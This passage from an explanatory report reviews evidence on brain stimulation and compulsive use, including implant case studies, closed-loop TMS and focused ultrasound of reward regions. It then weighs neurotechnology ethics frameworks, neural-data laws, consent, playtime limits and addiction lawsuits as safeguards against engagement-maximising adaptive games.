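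In people, wanting can even occur without any conscious feeling. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) cites an experiment in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug at doses too low to feel, and chose them over salt water. In another, thirsty people who were shown happy faces too briefly to notice then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people shown neutral faces, though their reported mood hadn't changed. If a stimulator worked like this, a company that asked testers whether it felt good would miss the effect.

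### Patients with implants

The first human experiments began in the 1950s, when Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, stimulated the brains of people with schizophrenia. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that the patients felt pleasure but the treatment worked poorly, and that complications such as infections and seizures were common at first.

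In 1963, Heath's group published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. He had a lever and a button, and the researchers kept changing which electrode each one activated. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* uses the experiment as a clear example of mind control.

Heath went further in 1972 with a 24-year-old gay man known as B-19, who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), B-19 had agreed to the implant, which Heath gave him for non-sexual reasons. Heath then tested whether pleasurable stimulation would get him to have sex with a female prostitute. This was an attempt at conversion therapy on a very vulnerable patient, and his consent to the implant does not excuse it. The case is also poor evidence of how stimulation affects desire, because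 it involved only one man, who was under heavy pressure.

The clearest case of compulsive use came from ordinary medical treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays signals such as touch and pain. She soon noticed that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, and she could adjust its strength with a dial.

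At her worst, she used the stimulator all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She kept using it despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. At times she begged someone to limit her access, then soon demanded the stimulator back.

The patient's use of deep brain stimulation fits the definition of compulsive use better than almost anything in the research on games or chatbots, because she tried to stop, failed, and continued despite serious harm. Portenoy et al. concluded that the case establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation, which seems right. But the stimulation also weakened the left side of her body and impaired her verbal skills, so its effects weren't limited to reward, and one patient can't show how many others would react the same way.

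A few other patients have enjoyed stimulation without such harm. Mind Hacks describes a man with an implant for Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" feeling he got from switching it on and off. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* (Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen, 2013) reports that stimulation caused orgasmic ecstasy in an epilepsy patient. But the doctors controlled the current, so that case doesn't show whether the patient would have used it compulsively.

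In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, the science writer Lone Frank discusses a case that Synofzik and colleagues published in 2012. A patient with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens asked for a higher setting because it felt good. Frank asks whether the doctor or the patient should choose the level. Asking for more happiness is not compulsive use, but a higher setting can turn a pleasant mood into mania, and a person in that state may judge poorly whether to turn it down.

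Such moods are fairly common among patients with implants for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Seven of the 18 people interviewed for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* had been hypomanic, meaning unusually energetic and elated, for about two days after a change of settings. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found it a bit too much. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* lists hypomanic symptoms in three of eight patients in one trial and four of eight in another.

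In another trial in that review, adjusting the stimulator resolved the problem. A system trained to maximise playing time might do the opposite if it learned that elated people play longer.

### Parkinson's disease and impulse control

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, and the main drugs for it replace dopamine or imitate its effects. Some patients begin to gamble compulsively while taking these drugs. Others feel compelled to take more than they need, even when this causes involuntary movements, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Addictive Disorders*.

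These cases may be more relevant to an adaptive game than the case of the woman with the dial. She became attached to the stimulation itself, whereas these patients developed a problem with an ordinary activity while a drug was changing their dopamine system. A stimulator might similarly make a game harder to stop playing without producing any feeling the player would seek out.

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's can reduce or worsen gambling. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* describes six patients who stopped gambling after surgery, although two of them later developed mania that made their gambling worse. Two others stopped within two months, but their doctors had also sharply reduced their dopamine drugs, which could explain the improvement. In other cases, gambling appeared or worsened after surgery even though the patients were taking less of these drugs. No controlled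 trials have tested deep brain stimulation for gambling disorder in people without Parkinson's.

The effect of stimulation can differ between rewards. In rats, stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating Parkinson's disease, reduced motivation for cocaine but increased it for food.

### How a closed-loop stimulator chooses its settings

An adaptive stimulator needs a measurement that shows whether its last setting worked. For Parkinson's disease, this could be the strength of a brain rhythm linked to the symptoms. UCSF's TN2 Lab is recruiting people for a study of individualised adaptive deep brain stimulation for opioid use disorder.

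A newer method lets software learn the settings by trial and error. Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, tested it on 25 healthy people using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil on the scalp sends a magnetic pulse into the brain. A pulse over the area that controls the hand makes a hand muscle twitch. The size of the twitch depends partly on when the pulse arrives in the cycle of a particular brain rhythm, and the software's job was to find the best moment:

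1. The software picks one of eight points in the cycle.
2. A device reads the EEG, predicts when that point will come and triggers the coils.
3. Sensors on the hand measure the muscle's response.
4. The software receives a reward based on the response and picks the next point.

The loop ran 400 times, with two to three seconds between trials. When the goal was a larger response, the reward was:

reward = current average response − 1.5 × average response before training

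Suppose the average response before training was 1 millivolt. A later average of 1.6 millivolts would give the software a reward of 0.1, and an average of 1.3 millivolts would give it a reward of −0.2. In other sessions the goal was a smaller response, and the software's reward increased as the response shrank.

This reward measured a muscle's response, not pleasure, and the coils targeted areas of the brain involved in movement.

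After the software had trained to produce larger responses, pulses at the moment it had learned produced responses about 38% larger than before, while pulses at random moments had no clear effect. Half an hour later, responses had increased whether the software had trained to raise or lower them. When people repeated the same kind of session, the software settled on a different moment each time, so it would have to learn again for every session. Humaidan and colleagues did not test whether the stimulation changed people's behaviour.

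A company could in principle give the same kind of software a different reward, such as minutes played. The software would learn much more slowly, because a playing session can last for hours, while a muscle responds almost at once. TMS also has trouble reaching deep regions. In this study, the electric field was probably too weak to activate brain cells directly at a depth of only 10–15 mm.

### Focused ultrasound

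Ultrasound can reach much deeper. Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025), in *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, used a device that could focus about 27 to 83 mm away. They scanned 26 healthy adults with MRI and simulated how the sound would travel through each person's skull. Each person had three sessions in random order: 80 seconds of ultrasound to the left nucleus accumbens, the same to a different region, and a sham session with sound but no ultrasound.

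After each session, people chose between symbols in a simple game. One symbol paid out 70% of the time and the other two 30%, and the best symbol changed every 25 trials. Ultrasound to the accumbens had several effects:

- People were more likely to repeat a choice that had just won.
- They learned faster from wins, but not from failures to win.
- Their accumbens responded more strongly when they expected a reward.
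- After a lucky win on a poor symbol, they tended to choose it again, which they did not do after the other sessions.

The last result is the most worrying for games with random prizes, such as loot boxes. But the effects were clearest about half an hour after the stimulation, so this method couldn't boost a player's reaction to one particular prize. Participants said they couldn't tell the sessions apart, which suggests the ultrasound gave them no obvious pleasure. The work on wanting and liking would predict a change in reward-driven behaviour without a noticeable feeling, although the game in the experiment measured learning more than wanting.

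The direction of the effect isn't settled either. When Yaakub and colleagues gave the same task to three patients with accumbens implants for severe anorexia, switching the implants on made the patients less likely to repeat a winning choice. The ultrasound may have excited the region while the implants suppressed it, or the patients may have reacted differently because they were already unusually sensitive to reward.

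Doctors are testing ultrasound of the same region as a treatment for addiction. In a trial that the Focused Ultrasound Foundation describes, eight people with long histories of opioid use each received 20 minutes of ultrasound from an MRI-guided hospital device. Their median craving when they saw drug cues fell from 6.9 out of 10 to 0.6 after 90 days. An earlier study of four people, covered in *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders*, also found that craving fell. Neither study had a group that received only sham treatment, so expectations and the patients' other treatment could explain some of the improvement.

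Results for other conditions are also early. *Depression in neurodegenerative disease* describes a trial of 19 people with depression who had improved more than the sham group after 24 hours but not after a week. *Focused ultrasound aimed deep into the brain may ease delusions* (Dolan, 2026) reports a moderate short-term drop in delusions among ten outpatients.

Experts have agreed on safety limits for this kind of ultrasound, and *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder* lists them among its key references. Those limits concern heat and mechanical damage, so a device could meet them and still encourage compulsive use. No published study appears to have let healthy people repeat accumbens ultrasound whenever they liked, which would be the closest human equivalent of Olds and Milner's lever experiment.

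### What companies have shown

The San Francisco company Nudge has built an ultrasound helmet that works inside an MRI machine, according to Nudge's *Our Mission, Technology, and Approach*. The scanner lets Nudge's researchers see where the ultrasound is focused. Nudge's *Studies* lists one study of healthy volunteers and one of people with tremor, and describes the second as "not a treatment study". The Focused Ultrasound Foundation's *Study Explores Neuromodulation for Essential Tremor Symptoms* calls the device investigational.

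Contrary Research, which writes for investors, reports that Nudge wants to make a headphone-like version of its device to improve mood and cognition in healthy people. Nudge's *About Our Studies* cites research on the nucleus accumbens and craving, so the company is interested in reward regions. However, it does not appear to have shown a wearable device that can reach them.

The Chinese company Gestala raised 570 million yuan within about six months of its founding. Its chief executive told 钱 (*成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”*, 2026) that the company would move from medical devices to home treatment and then to consumer electronics. In July 2026, he promised the first clinical data, on chronic pain, by the end of the year. Scott (*Grey Matter unveils depression-fighting ultrasound helmet*, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Grey Matter has unveiled an ultrasound helmet for depression but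 has not yet begun its clinical trial.

Precision is probably the hard part for all of these devices. Yaakub and colleagues needed an MRI scan and a simulation for each participant, then tracked the device's position during the session. A consumer would have to hit the same small target at home, through hair, with a headset that might slip. Consumers can already buy headsets that pass a weak electric current through the scalp, but the current spreads too widely to target a specific deep region.

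### From a few patients to millions of users

The implant cases prove that direct stimulation can lead to compulsive use, but we can't calculate a rate from them. Doctors are more likely to publish a dramatic case than an uneventful one, and nobody knows how many patients had the same opportunity to overuse their stimulators. Three cases would be a rate of 0.3% among 1,000 such patients, but only 0.01% among 30,000.

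The patients also had serious illnesses, and their electrodes sat inside the brain for months or years. A headset would probably have a weaker and less precise effect on a healthy person. But unlike a patient, a consumer might have no doctor to lower the setting, only software whose objective is to keep them playing.

The general findings are more likely to apply to consumer devices than the individual cases are. Wanting can increase without pleasure in both people and rats, and a drug that changes dopamine activity can make an ordinary activity compulsive. These findings are good reasons to test any consumer stimulator for its effect on behaviour before selling it, but they are not evidence that such a product exists or would work. UNESCO's standards for neurotechnology already specifically address the dopamine reward system.

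For now, an adaptive game without a stimulator is the more realistic risk, because its parts are already on sale. Two results would make stimulation a much more urgent concern: a wearable device that reliably reached the nucleus accumbens without an MRI scan, and an experiment in which healthy people kept choosing another dose after they had meant to stop.

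## Ethics frameworks and laws for neurotechnology

UNESCO's standards for neurotechnology address compulsive use directly, but they aren't binding. Binding laws mostly protect brain data, and a company with the user's consent could usually still use that data to keep them playing. Requiring consent helps prevent secret data collection, but it is a weak safeguard against a system that changes what people want.

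### What UNESCO recommends

UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance on which countries can base national policies. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests that the recommendation might still support enforcement of existing privacy laws, and notes that an earlier UNESCO recommendation partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

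A brochure from UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the UK summarises the paragraphs most relevant to compulsive use. They ask governments to:

- prevent neurotechnology from causing harm or enabling manipulation, "especially if devices exploit the dopamine reward system" (paragraphs 132 and 138)
- make specific rules to protect children and adolescents from compulsive use of neurogaming and digital recreational platforms (138 and 145)
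- ensure that products such as headsets and earbuds with neural sensors have simple opt-out features (139)
- address the ethical and human rights questions that arise from closed-loop environments, recommender systems and nudging (140)

The dopamine provision is the hardest to apply. Food, music and ordinary games can all activate the dopamine system, so a broad reading would cover almost anything people enjoy, while a narrow one might cover only stimulators, such as the ultrasound devices that target the nucleus accumbens. Regulators also can't easily check what a game does to a player's dopamine. Checking whether players keep playing past the time they meant to stop would be simpler and closer to the harm.

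The provision on children is broader, because "digital recreational platforms" could include games without neural sensors. For games that have them, paragraph 64 may matter more. It permits neurotechnology for children when it is medical, or when it is well justified, scientifically proven and in the child's best interests. A headset that read a child's EEG to make a game more gripping would probably fail that test, even if no one had shown it to be addictive.

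Letting users opt out of neural data collection would protect their privacy more than it would reduce compulsive use. If Dana switched off her headset's EEG sensors, the game would still have a record of her choices and her conversations with its characters, which probably reveal more about her motives than EEG does. Letting her switch off the game's adaptation to her would do more to reduce compulsive use.

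The May 2025 draft, which The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) quotes at length, was more specific about closed loops. Its example was an immersive device that adjusts an experience to signals from the user, which describes Dana's game almost exactly. The draft asked governments to do three things about such devices:

- require companies to disclose clearly how they use the data
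- prohibit real-time behavioural modification without prior, free and informed consent
- create safeguards against practices that exploit people's psychological vulnerabilities in real time

The second of these allows the modification if the user agrees. The draft was stricter about marketing to sleeping people, who can't weigh up an advertisement, and recommended that governments ban it outright. Dana is awake and can weigh up a game, but her judgement may become less reliable as the game changes what she wants.

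### Why the Recommendation covers eye tracking and heart rate

The Recommendation also covers data from devices that are not neurotechnology, such as eye trackers and pulse sensors, when that data can be used to infer mental states such as emotions. According to UNESCO's brochure, this is because such data raises similar ethical and human rights issues to neural data. For example, if a company can tell from a user's pulse and gaze that a scene frightens her, a rule that protected only her EEG data would not keep her fear private.

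Much therefore depends on how a company uses the data. A fitness app that uses someone's heart rate to count calories raises little concern, but a game that uses it to estimate fear raises much more. Even a wrong estimate can matter, because the game could still use it to steer the player.

It is less clear how far this category extends. The brochure's examples are all bodily data: eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance. The draft's wording, "non-neural data allowing cognitive states inferences", could also cover conversation, since Dana's remark about a bad day at work is strong evidence of her mood. That reading would include the most informative data a game has, but it might make the special category too broad to serve its purpose.

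### Earlier codes

In 2016, the philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger published *Real Virtuality*, a proposed code of conduct for VR. They listed addiction among the risks of long-term immersion, along with manipulation of people's sense of agency and psychological changes that users might not notice. They wanted researchers to warn participants that VR can have lasting effects on behaviour, some still unknown, and they called for long-term studies. The code's main weakness was that it was voluntary and most of its specific rules were for researchers, while companies were about to sell headsets to millions of people.

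The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in 2019. Its nine principles include protecting personal brain data, assessing safety, and anticipating misuse. The recommendation is non-binding, was written largely with health uses in mind, and doesn't single out compulsive gaming. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes an October 2026 OECD paper that includes personalisation among the growing commercial uses of neurodata.

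UNESCO's Recommendation is backed by a wider membership than these and addresses compulsive use much more directly. *Ethical Issues of Neurotechnology*, an earlier report by UNESCO's advisers, warns in its foreword that industry has set up neuromarketing units to evaluate "and even alter consumer preferences".

### Neurorights and cognitive liberty

Some researchers want new human rights that would give stronger protection. In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues promote five "neurorights": mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to enhancement and protection from biased algorithms. The Neurorights Foundation aims to embed such protections in international human rights law, according to its *Advocacy* page.

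Cognitive liberty is the broadest of these ideas. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, who co-chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation, describes it as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It includes freedom from interference and the freedom to alter one's own mind, for example with a drug or a device.

In a case of compulsive use, those two freedoms can conflict, and the right to cognitive liberty doesn't establish which one should take priority. Dana could invoke it to demand protection from a game that manipulates her, and a month later invoke it against anyone who tried to limit her access.

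In *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022), the legal philosopher Jan Christoph Bublitz argues that adding new rights can weaken existing ones, and that the neurorights proposal treats the brain as more exceptional than it is. International law already protects freedom of thought and privacy, so courts could develop those rights instead. Supporters of neurorights reply that the drafters of the existing rights did not have brain-reading devices in mind, and that courts could take decades to adapt them.

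Bublitz's objection seems largely right for compulsive use. Most of the work in applying a right to free will would still be specifying which kinds of influence violate it.

### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling

Chile was the first country to protect brain data in its constitution. Its 2021 amendment requires the law to safeguard brain activity and the information that comes from it, as part of people's physical and psychological integrity.

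Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, soon tested it in court. He had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and found that he could not export his own recordings without paying for a licence, while the company kept a copy on its servers. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. It held that accepting the general terms was not enough and that Emotiv needed his specific consent to use the data for research.

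The ruling suggests that a court may reject a vague, all-purpose agreement. But the case concerned how a company kept and used recordings. Girardi did not claim that the headset had changed his behaviour, so the ruling offers little guidance on an adaptive game whose player had given specific consent.

### US laws in late 2026

Interest in neural data laws grew partly because companies had so much freedom with customers' neural data. In a 2024 Neurorights Foundation survey, 29 of 30 neurotechnology companies had virtually unlimited access to that data, according to Pluribus News' *Which tech bills Newsom signed, vetoed*. 虎嗅网's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) adds that two-thirds could share it with third parties.

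By late 2026, six US states had passed laws protecting neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) lists the first five: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's governor signed the sixth on September 2, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to FPF's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

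The bills have been popular with politicians of both parties. California's passed 38–0 and 76–0, according to Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, even though the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it. But tougher proposals have struggled. A second California bill, SB 44, would have stopped companies from using data from brain-computer interfaces for anything except the purpose they collected it for. It failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *Brain-computer interfaces*.

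An earlier version of Vermont's bill contained the provision most relevant to compulsive use, which would have prohibited devices from bypassing people's conscious decision-making without their consent. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that this version also defined "conscious bypass" and would have let individuals sue. The final law, Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), dropped that provision. It lists six rights, including protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, but doesn't define neurological terms or set penalties. The state's AI advisory council must propose definitions by January 15, 2027.

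The United States has no federal law on neural data. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act under its general powers against unfair or deceptive uses of this data. Three Democratic senators introduced the *MIND Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025, but it would mainly order the FTC to carry out a study. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

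The study would cover neural data as well as eye tracking, heart rate variability, voice analysis and behavioural data that can reveal someone's mental state. The FTC would have to consider sectors where recommendations or design "intentionally amplify addictive use", and recommend which uses to prohibit even when the individual consents. None of the state laws goes that far for a consumer game.

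### One headset under eight sets of rules

Suppose Dana buys a headset that records her pupils and her EEG. On first use, she agrees to an on-screen notice that the game uses "eye and brain signals to personalise your experience". The system then learns which signals come before she quits, and changes the game when it detects them.

No court appears to have applied any of these rules to a game like this, so the table gives the most likely reading of each.

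| Rules | Her EEG | Her pupil data | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Probably not protected, because the game doesn't use it to identify her | Probably not protected | Adapt the game |
| California | Protected when the company uses it to infer things about her | Unclear | Adapt the game, though she can ask it to limit some uses |
| Montana | Protected, if the law applies to the company | Excluded | Adapt the game with her consent |
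| Connecticut | Protected | Probably excluded | Adapt the game with her consent |
| Vermont | Protected in principle | Unclear | Adapt the game, if her consent counts as authorisation |
| Delaware, from January 2027 | Protected | Protected only if it reveals something in a sensitive category | Adapt the game with her consent, if the data use is necessary and proportionate |
| Chile | Protected | Unclear | Probably adapt the game with specific consent |
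| UNESCO (not binding) | Protected | Protected when used to infer mental states | Adapt the game with her consent, but not manipulate her |

Most of the differences between the state laws come from their definitions. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the definitions in the first four states. Colorado protects neural data as a kind of "biological data", a category limited to data that a company uses or intends to use for identification. Companies rarely use brain signals to identify people, so Colorado's law, the country's first on neural data, may cover very little of what consumer devices do.

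Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). California's law also covers the nerves in the rest of the body but excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information", which it does not define.

Montana's law explicitly excludes pupil dilation. MoFo (2025) gives a similar example of a memory test, in which the law would protect the signals from an EEG headset but not data on the wearer's sweating. The text of Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025) has two more gaps. Its duties apply to businesses that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data, probably because legislators added neural data to a genetics law without changing which businesses it covered. A games company that does neither may therefore have no duties under the law. The law also requires consent for some marketing, but its definition of "marketing"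 excludes customised content and offers inside a company's own apps, which is where an adaptive game would make them.

Delaware's law looks strongest because it requires more than consent. The company's use of sensitive data must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it has disclosed. But if the company has told Dana that it reads her EEG to make the game more engaging, reading her EEG may well be necessary for that purpose. The test limits how much data a company uses to reach its goal and may do little to limit the goal itself. A regulator could argue that reading someone's EEG to gain 20 minutes of play is disproportionate, though nobody has yet tried this.

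Delaware also goes further on inferences. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* explains that an inference counts as sensitive when a company uses it to reveal a sensitive category. If the game inferred from Dana's pupils and playing hours that she was depressed, that would probably qualify as health information. An inference that she was bored and about to leave might not qualify, although it matters more for compulsive use.

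These gaps matter more because the system doesn't depend on EEG. A company could avoid most state rules on neural data by removing the EEG sensors and relying on pupil measurements, clicks and conversation. General privacy laws would still apply, but Dana's experience that evening might not change much.

The laws also cover brain stimulators poorly. An ultrasound headband that altered the reward system without recording anything would produce little or no neural data, so the neural data laws of the five states other than Vermont would offer little protection. Vermont's list of rights and Chile's constitution at least mention interference with the mind, and medical device and product safety rules might also apply.

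### Regulating data or regulating its use

Several critics think lawmakers were wrong to focus on neural data. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is not enough to protect the privacy of the mind. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) similarly argues that rules on uses could restrain companies without obstructing basic neuroscience research.

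Victory explains why a better definition of neural data won't solve the problem. Typing involves signals from the brain to the hands, so a broad definition could count every keystroke as neural data. A narrow definition leaves out heart rate, breathing and speech, which together can reveal as much about someone's emotions as a brain recording can.

Rules about what data a company may collect, keep or sell are easier to enforce than rules about how data is used. An inspector can check whether a company stored or sold EEG recordings, but would need much more evidence to show that it used them to exploit someone. The two approaches can also work together, since records of what a company collected would help show how it used the data. For compulsive use, though, rules about how data is used matter more, because the harm comes from what the game does with a signal rather than where the signal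 came from.

### Consent when wanting changes

Requiring consent can stop a company from reading Dana's brain signals without telling her, and it gives her a chance to refuse. It also leaves adults free to choose experiences that will change what they want.

But consent depends on people knowing roughly what they are agreeing to. Montana's legislators found that even people who consent "are unlikely to be fully aware" of what information they are sharing. An adaptive system adds a second problem, because on Dana's first day even the company doesn't know what the system will learn about her. The phrase "personalise your experience" is accurate but gives her almost no information. A more honest notice would read, "This game learns when you are about to stop and tries to change your mind." Some people would refuse after reading that, so better notices are worth having.

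If the notice also warned that 3% of players lose control of their use, Dana could sensibly accept that risk and still turn out to be one of the 3%. People accept similar risks when they go skiing, but a broken leg doesn't make anyone want to ski more. If the game harms Dana by making her want to play more, the harm also weakens her ability to withdraw.

The usual answer is to make consent easy to revoke or to ask for it repeatedly. UNESCO's draft called for consent to be "dynamic" and "iterative", and Vermont's law recognises a right to change one's decision about neurotechnology. This helps people who come to dislike the product. It may do least for compulsive users, as an invented example shows. A company asks 1,000 players every month whether they still agree, and 50 of them are struggling to limit their use. Each month, 10% of the other players say no and leave, but only 4% of the strugglers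 do, because they want the game more:

- other players left after 12 months: 950 × 0.9¹² ≈ 268
- struggling players left after 12 months: 50 × 0.96¹² ≈ 31
- share who are struggling: 31 / 299 ≈ 10%, up from 5%

Everyone who remains has agreed 12 times, yet the share with a problem has doubled. The result depends on the assumption that people with a problem refuse less often than others. Some might refuse more often, particularly if the company asked them the next morning rather than during a session.

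The timing matters because people who struggle with compulsive use often want different things at different moments. The woman with the brain implant is an extreme case. She begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back. Under a rule that always followed her latest decision, she would have gotten it back.

People can also consent in advance to limits on their use. Dana could tell the headset at lunchtime to end the game at 11, and authorise it to ignore her if she objects that night. This gives priority to the decision she made when the game wasn't influencing her. It risks holding people to plans they have good reason to change, but the harm is small if she can alter the limit the next day. It wouldn't help if, after months of play, she no longer wanted a limit even at lunchtime.

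A rule for that situation would have to apply regardless of consent. UNESCO's draft contained a general rule that neurotechnology should never unduly influence or manipulate people. It is hard to make such a rule specific enough to enforce without also banning useful treatments, since ultrasound for addiction tries to change what a patient wants. One narrow version would forbid companies from using neural or bodily data to detect that a player is about to stop and then trying to delay them. Dana could still choose a game that adapted to her brain signals, but her consent would not permit the company to use those signals to keep her playing when she was about to stop.

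## Time limits, warnings and lawsuits over addictive design

Some safeguards apply regardless of what the user has agreed to. China limits how long children can play online games, and in 2026 a US jury held two social media companies liable for harm to a user who said she had become addicted. Time limits can reduce use when companies enforce them, but there is little evidence that they reduce compulsive use. Many of these safeguards depend on a product having the same features for everyone or a session having a clear length, and an adaptive world may have neither.

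### China's playtime limits

In November 2019, China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 pm and 8 am. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players have to register with an official ID, and games log minors out when their time is up.

The largest evaluation found no sign that the 2019 rule reduced heavy gaming. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed about seven billion hours of play from 2.4 billion player profiles in China. They compared the 11 weeks before the rule with the 11 weeks after it, and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of profiles with heavy play in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, an odds ratio of 1.14.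 They had decided in advance that only a doubling would be meaningful. Heavy play rose even more in Sweden, Belgium and Poland in the same period, so the rule probably didn't cause the increase.

However, the data did not include players' ages, and most of the players were probably adults. Zendle and colleagues cite a report by the gaming company Tencent that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime in its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in this study and the rule had stopped all of them from playing heavily, the rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, a drop that ordinary changes in adult play could easily have hidden. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule, so the earlier share may have been higher, but the study still can't show whether the rule worked for minors.

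The data also came mainly from games by small developers, who may have enforced the rule less strictly than Tencent did. Some minors may have moved to these games when the larger ones restricted them. Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for their results is that the policy was ineffective, but their data can't establish this because it doesn't include players' ages.

A survey that did record age suggests the stricter 2021 rule reduced gaming. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* compared high-school students under 18 with those aged 18 or 19, before and after the rule. Relative to the older students, the minors' internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day, from an average of 259 minutes. The share who played games at all fell by about 10 percentage points, from 58%. These are self-reports, and teenagers may not admit to breaking the rule. Wang cites reports that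 about a third of minors used their parents' accounts to get around it.

The time minors saved brought no measurable improvement in their study, grades or health, and their reported well-being fell slightly. Wang did not measure compulsive use, so the few who had been playing compulsively may still have benefited.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, came closer to measuring it. They surveyed 459 rural adolescents three times, starting in September 2021. About a third initially scored above the cut-off for smartphone addiction. Over a year, this group's average time on phone games fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week, and their average addiction score fell from 41.4 to 29.6 on a scale from 10 to 60, below the cut-off.

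The study is weak evidence that the rule reduced compulsive gaming. Everyone in it was subject to the rule, so there was no comparison group, and the adolescents were a year older by the end. The questionnaire also measured problems with smartphones in general. High scores usually drift back towards the average, but this can't explain the whole change, because the average for all 459 adolescents also fell, from about 27 to 24.

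South Korea tried a curfew instead of a daily limit. From 2011, its "Cinderella law" barred online game companies from serving people under 16 between midnight and 6 am. The country abolished the law in 2021 because it was outdated and basically ineffective, according to Yang and colleagues. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of self-reported data that found the curfew did not reduce playtime.

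A time limit needs only a clock and a way to identify the player, so it would work even on a game that differs for every user. It would also remove some of the reward for keeping people in the game. If Dana had used up a two-hour daily limit, sending a friendly character to keep her playing would not add to her time in the game. But the limit would not change what happens during those two hours. The system could still increase her total playing time by getting her to use the full two hours every day, and she might spend the rest of the day thinking about the game.

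### Break reminders and self-set limits

Reminders leave the decision to the user, and their measured effects are small. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online casino that began showing a pop-up message to people who had played 1,000 slot machine games in a row. Nine times as many people stopped at that point as before, but they were still only about 1% of those who reached it. The effect might differ in a VR game, where a message can fill the player's whole view.

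Limits that people set for themselves have done better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomised trial with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app that let them set their own daily time limits. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 minutes less a day on social media, web browsers and YouTube, a fall of 16%. Nobody paid them to set limits, and most could override them.

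Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that is roughly right, many people without a disorder spend more time on these apps than they want to. The trial also supports letting Dana tell her headset at lunchtime to end the game at 11. But the trial measured time rather than loss of control, and people with a serious problem might not set a limit or might override it every night.

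A reminder also works best if the product around it doesn't react to it. The slot machine did nothing in response to the pop-up, whereas a system that maximises minutes would record what happened after every reminder. It might learn that Dana ignores a reminder if a character calls out to her just as it appears. A limit the user sets is less vulnerable to this if the headset enforces it and the game can't reopen the decision.

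### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and AP (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed.

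The same week, a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for endangering children and misleading users about the safety of its platforms (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). The Los Angeles case is more relevant here because it was about compulsive use.

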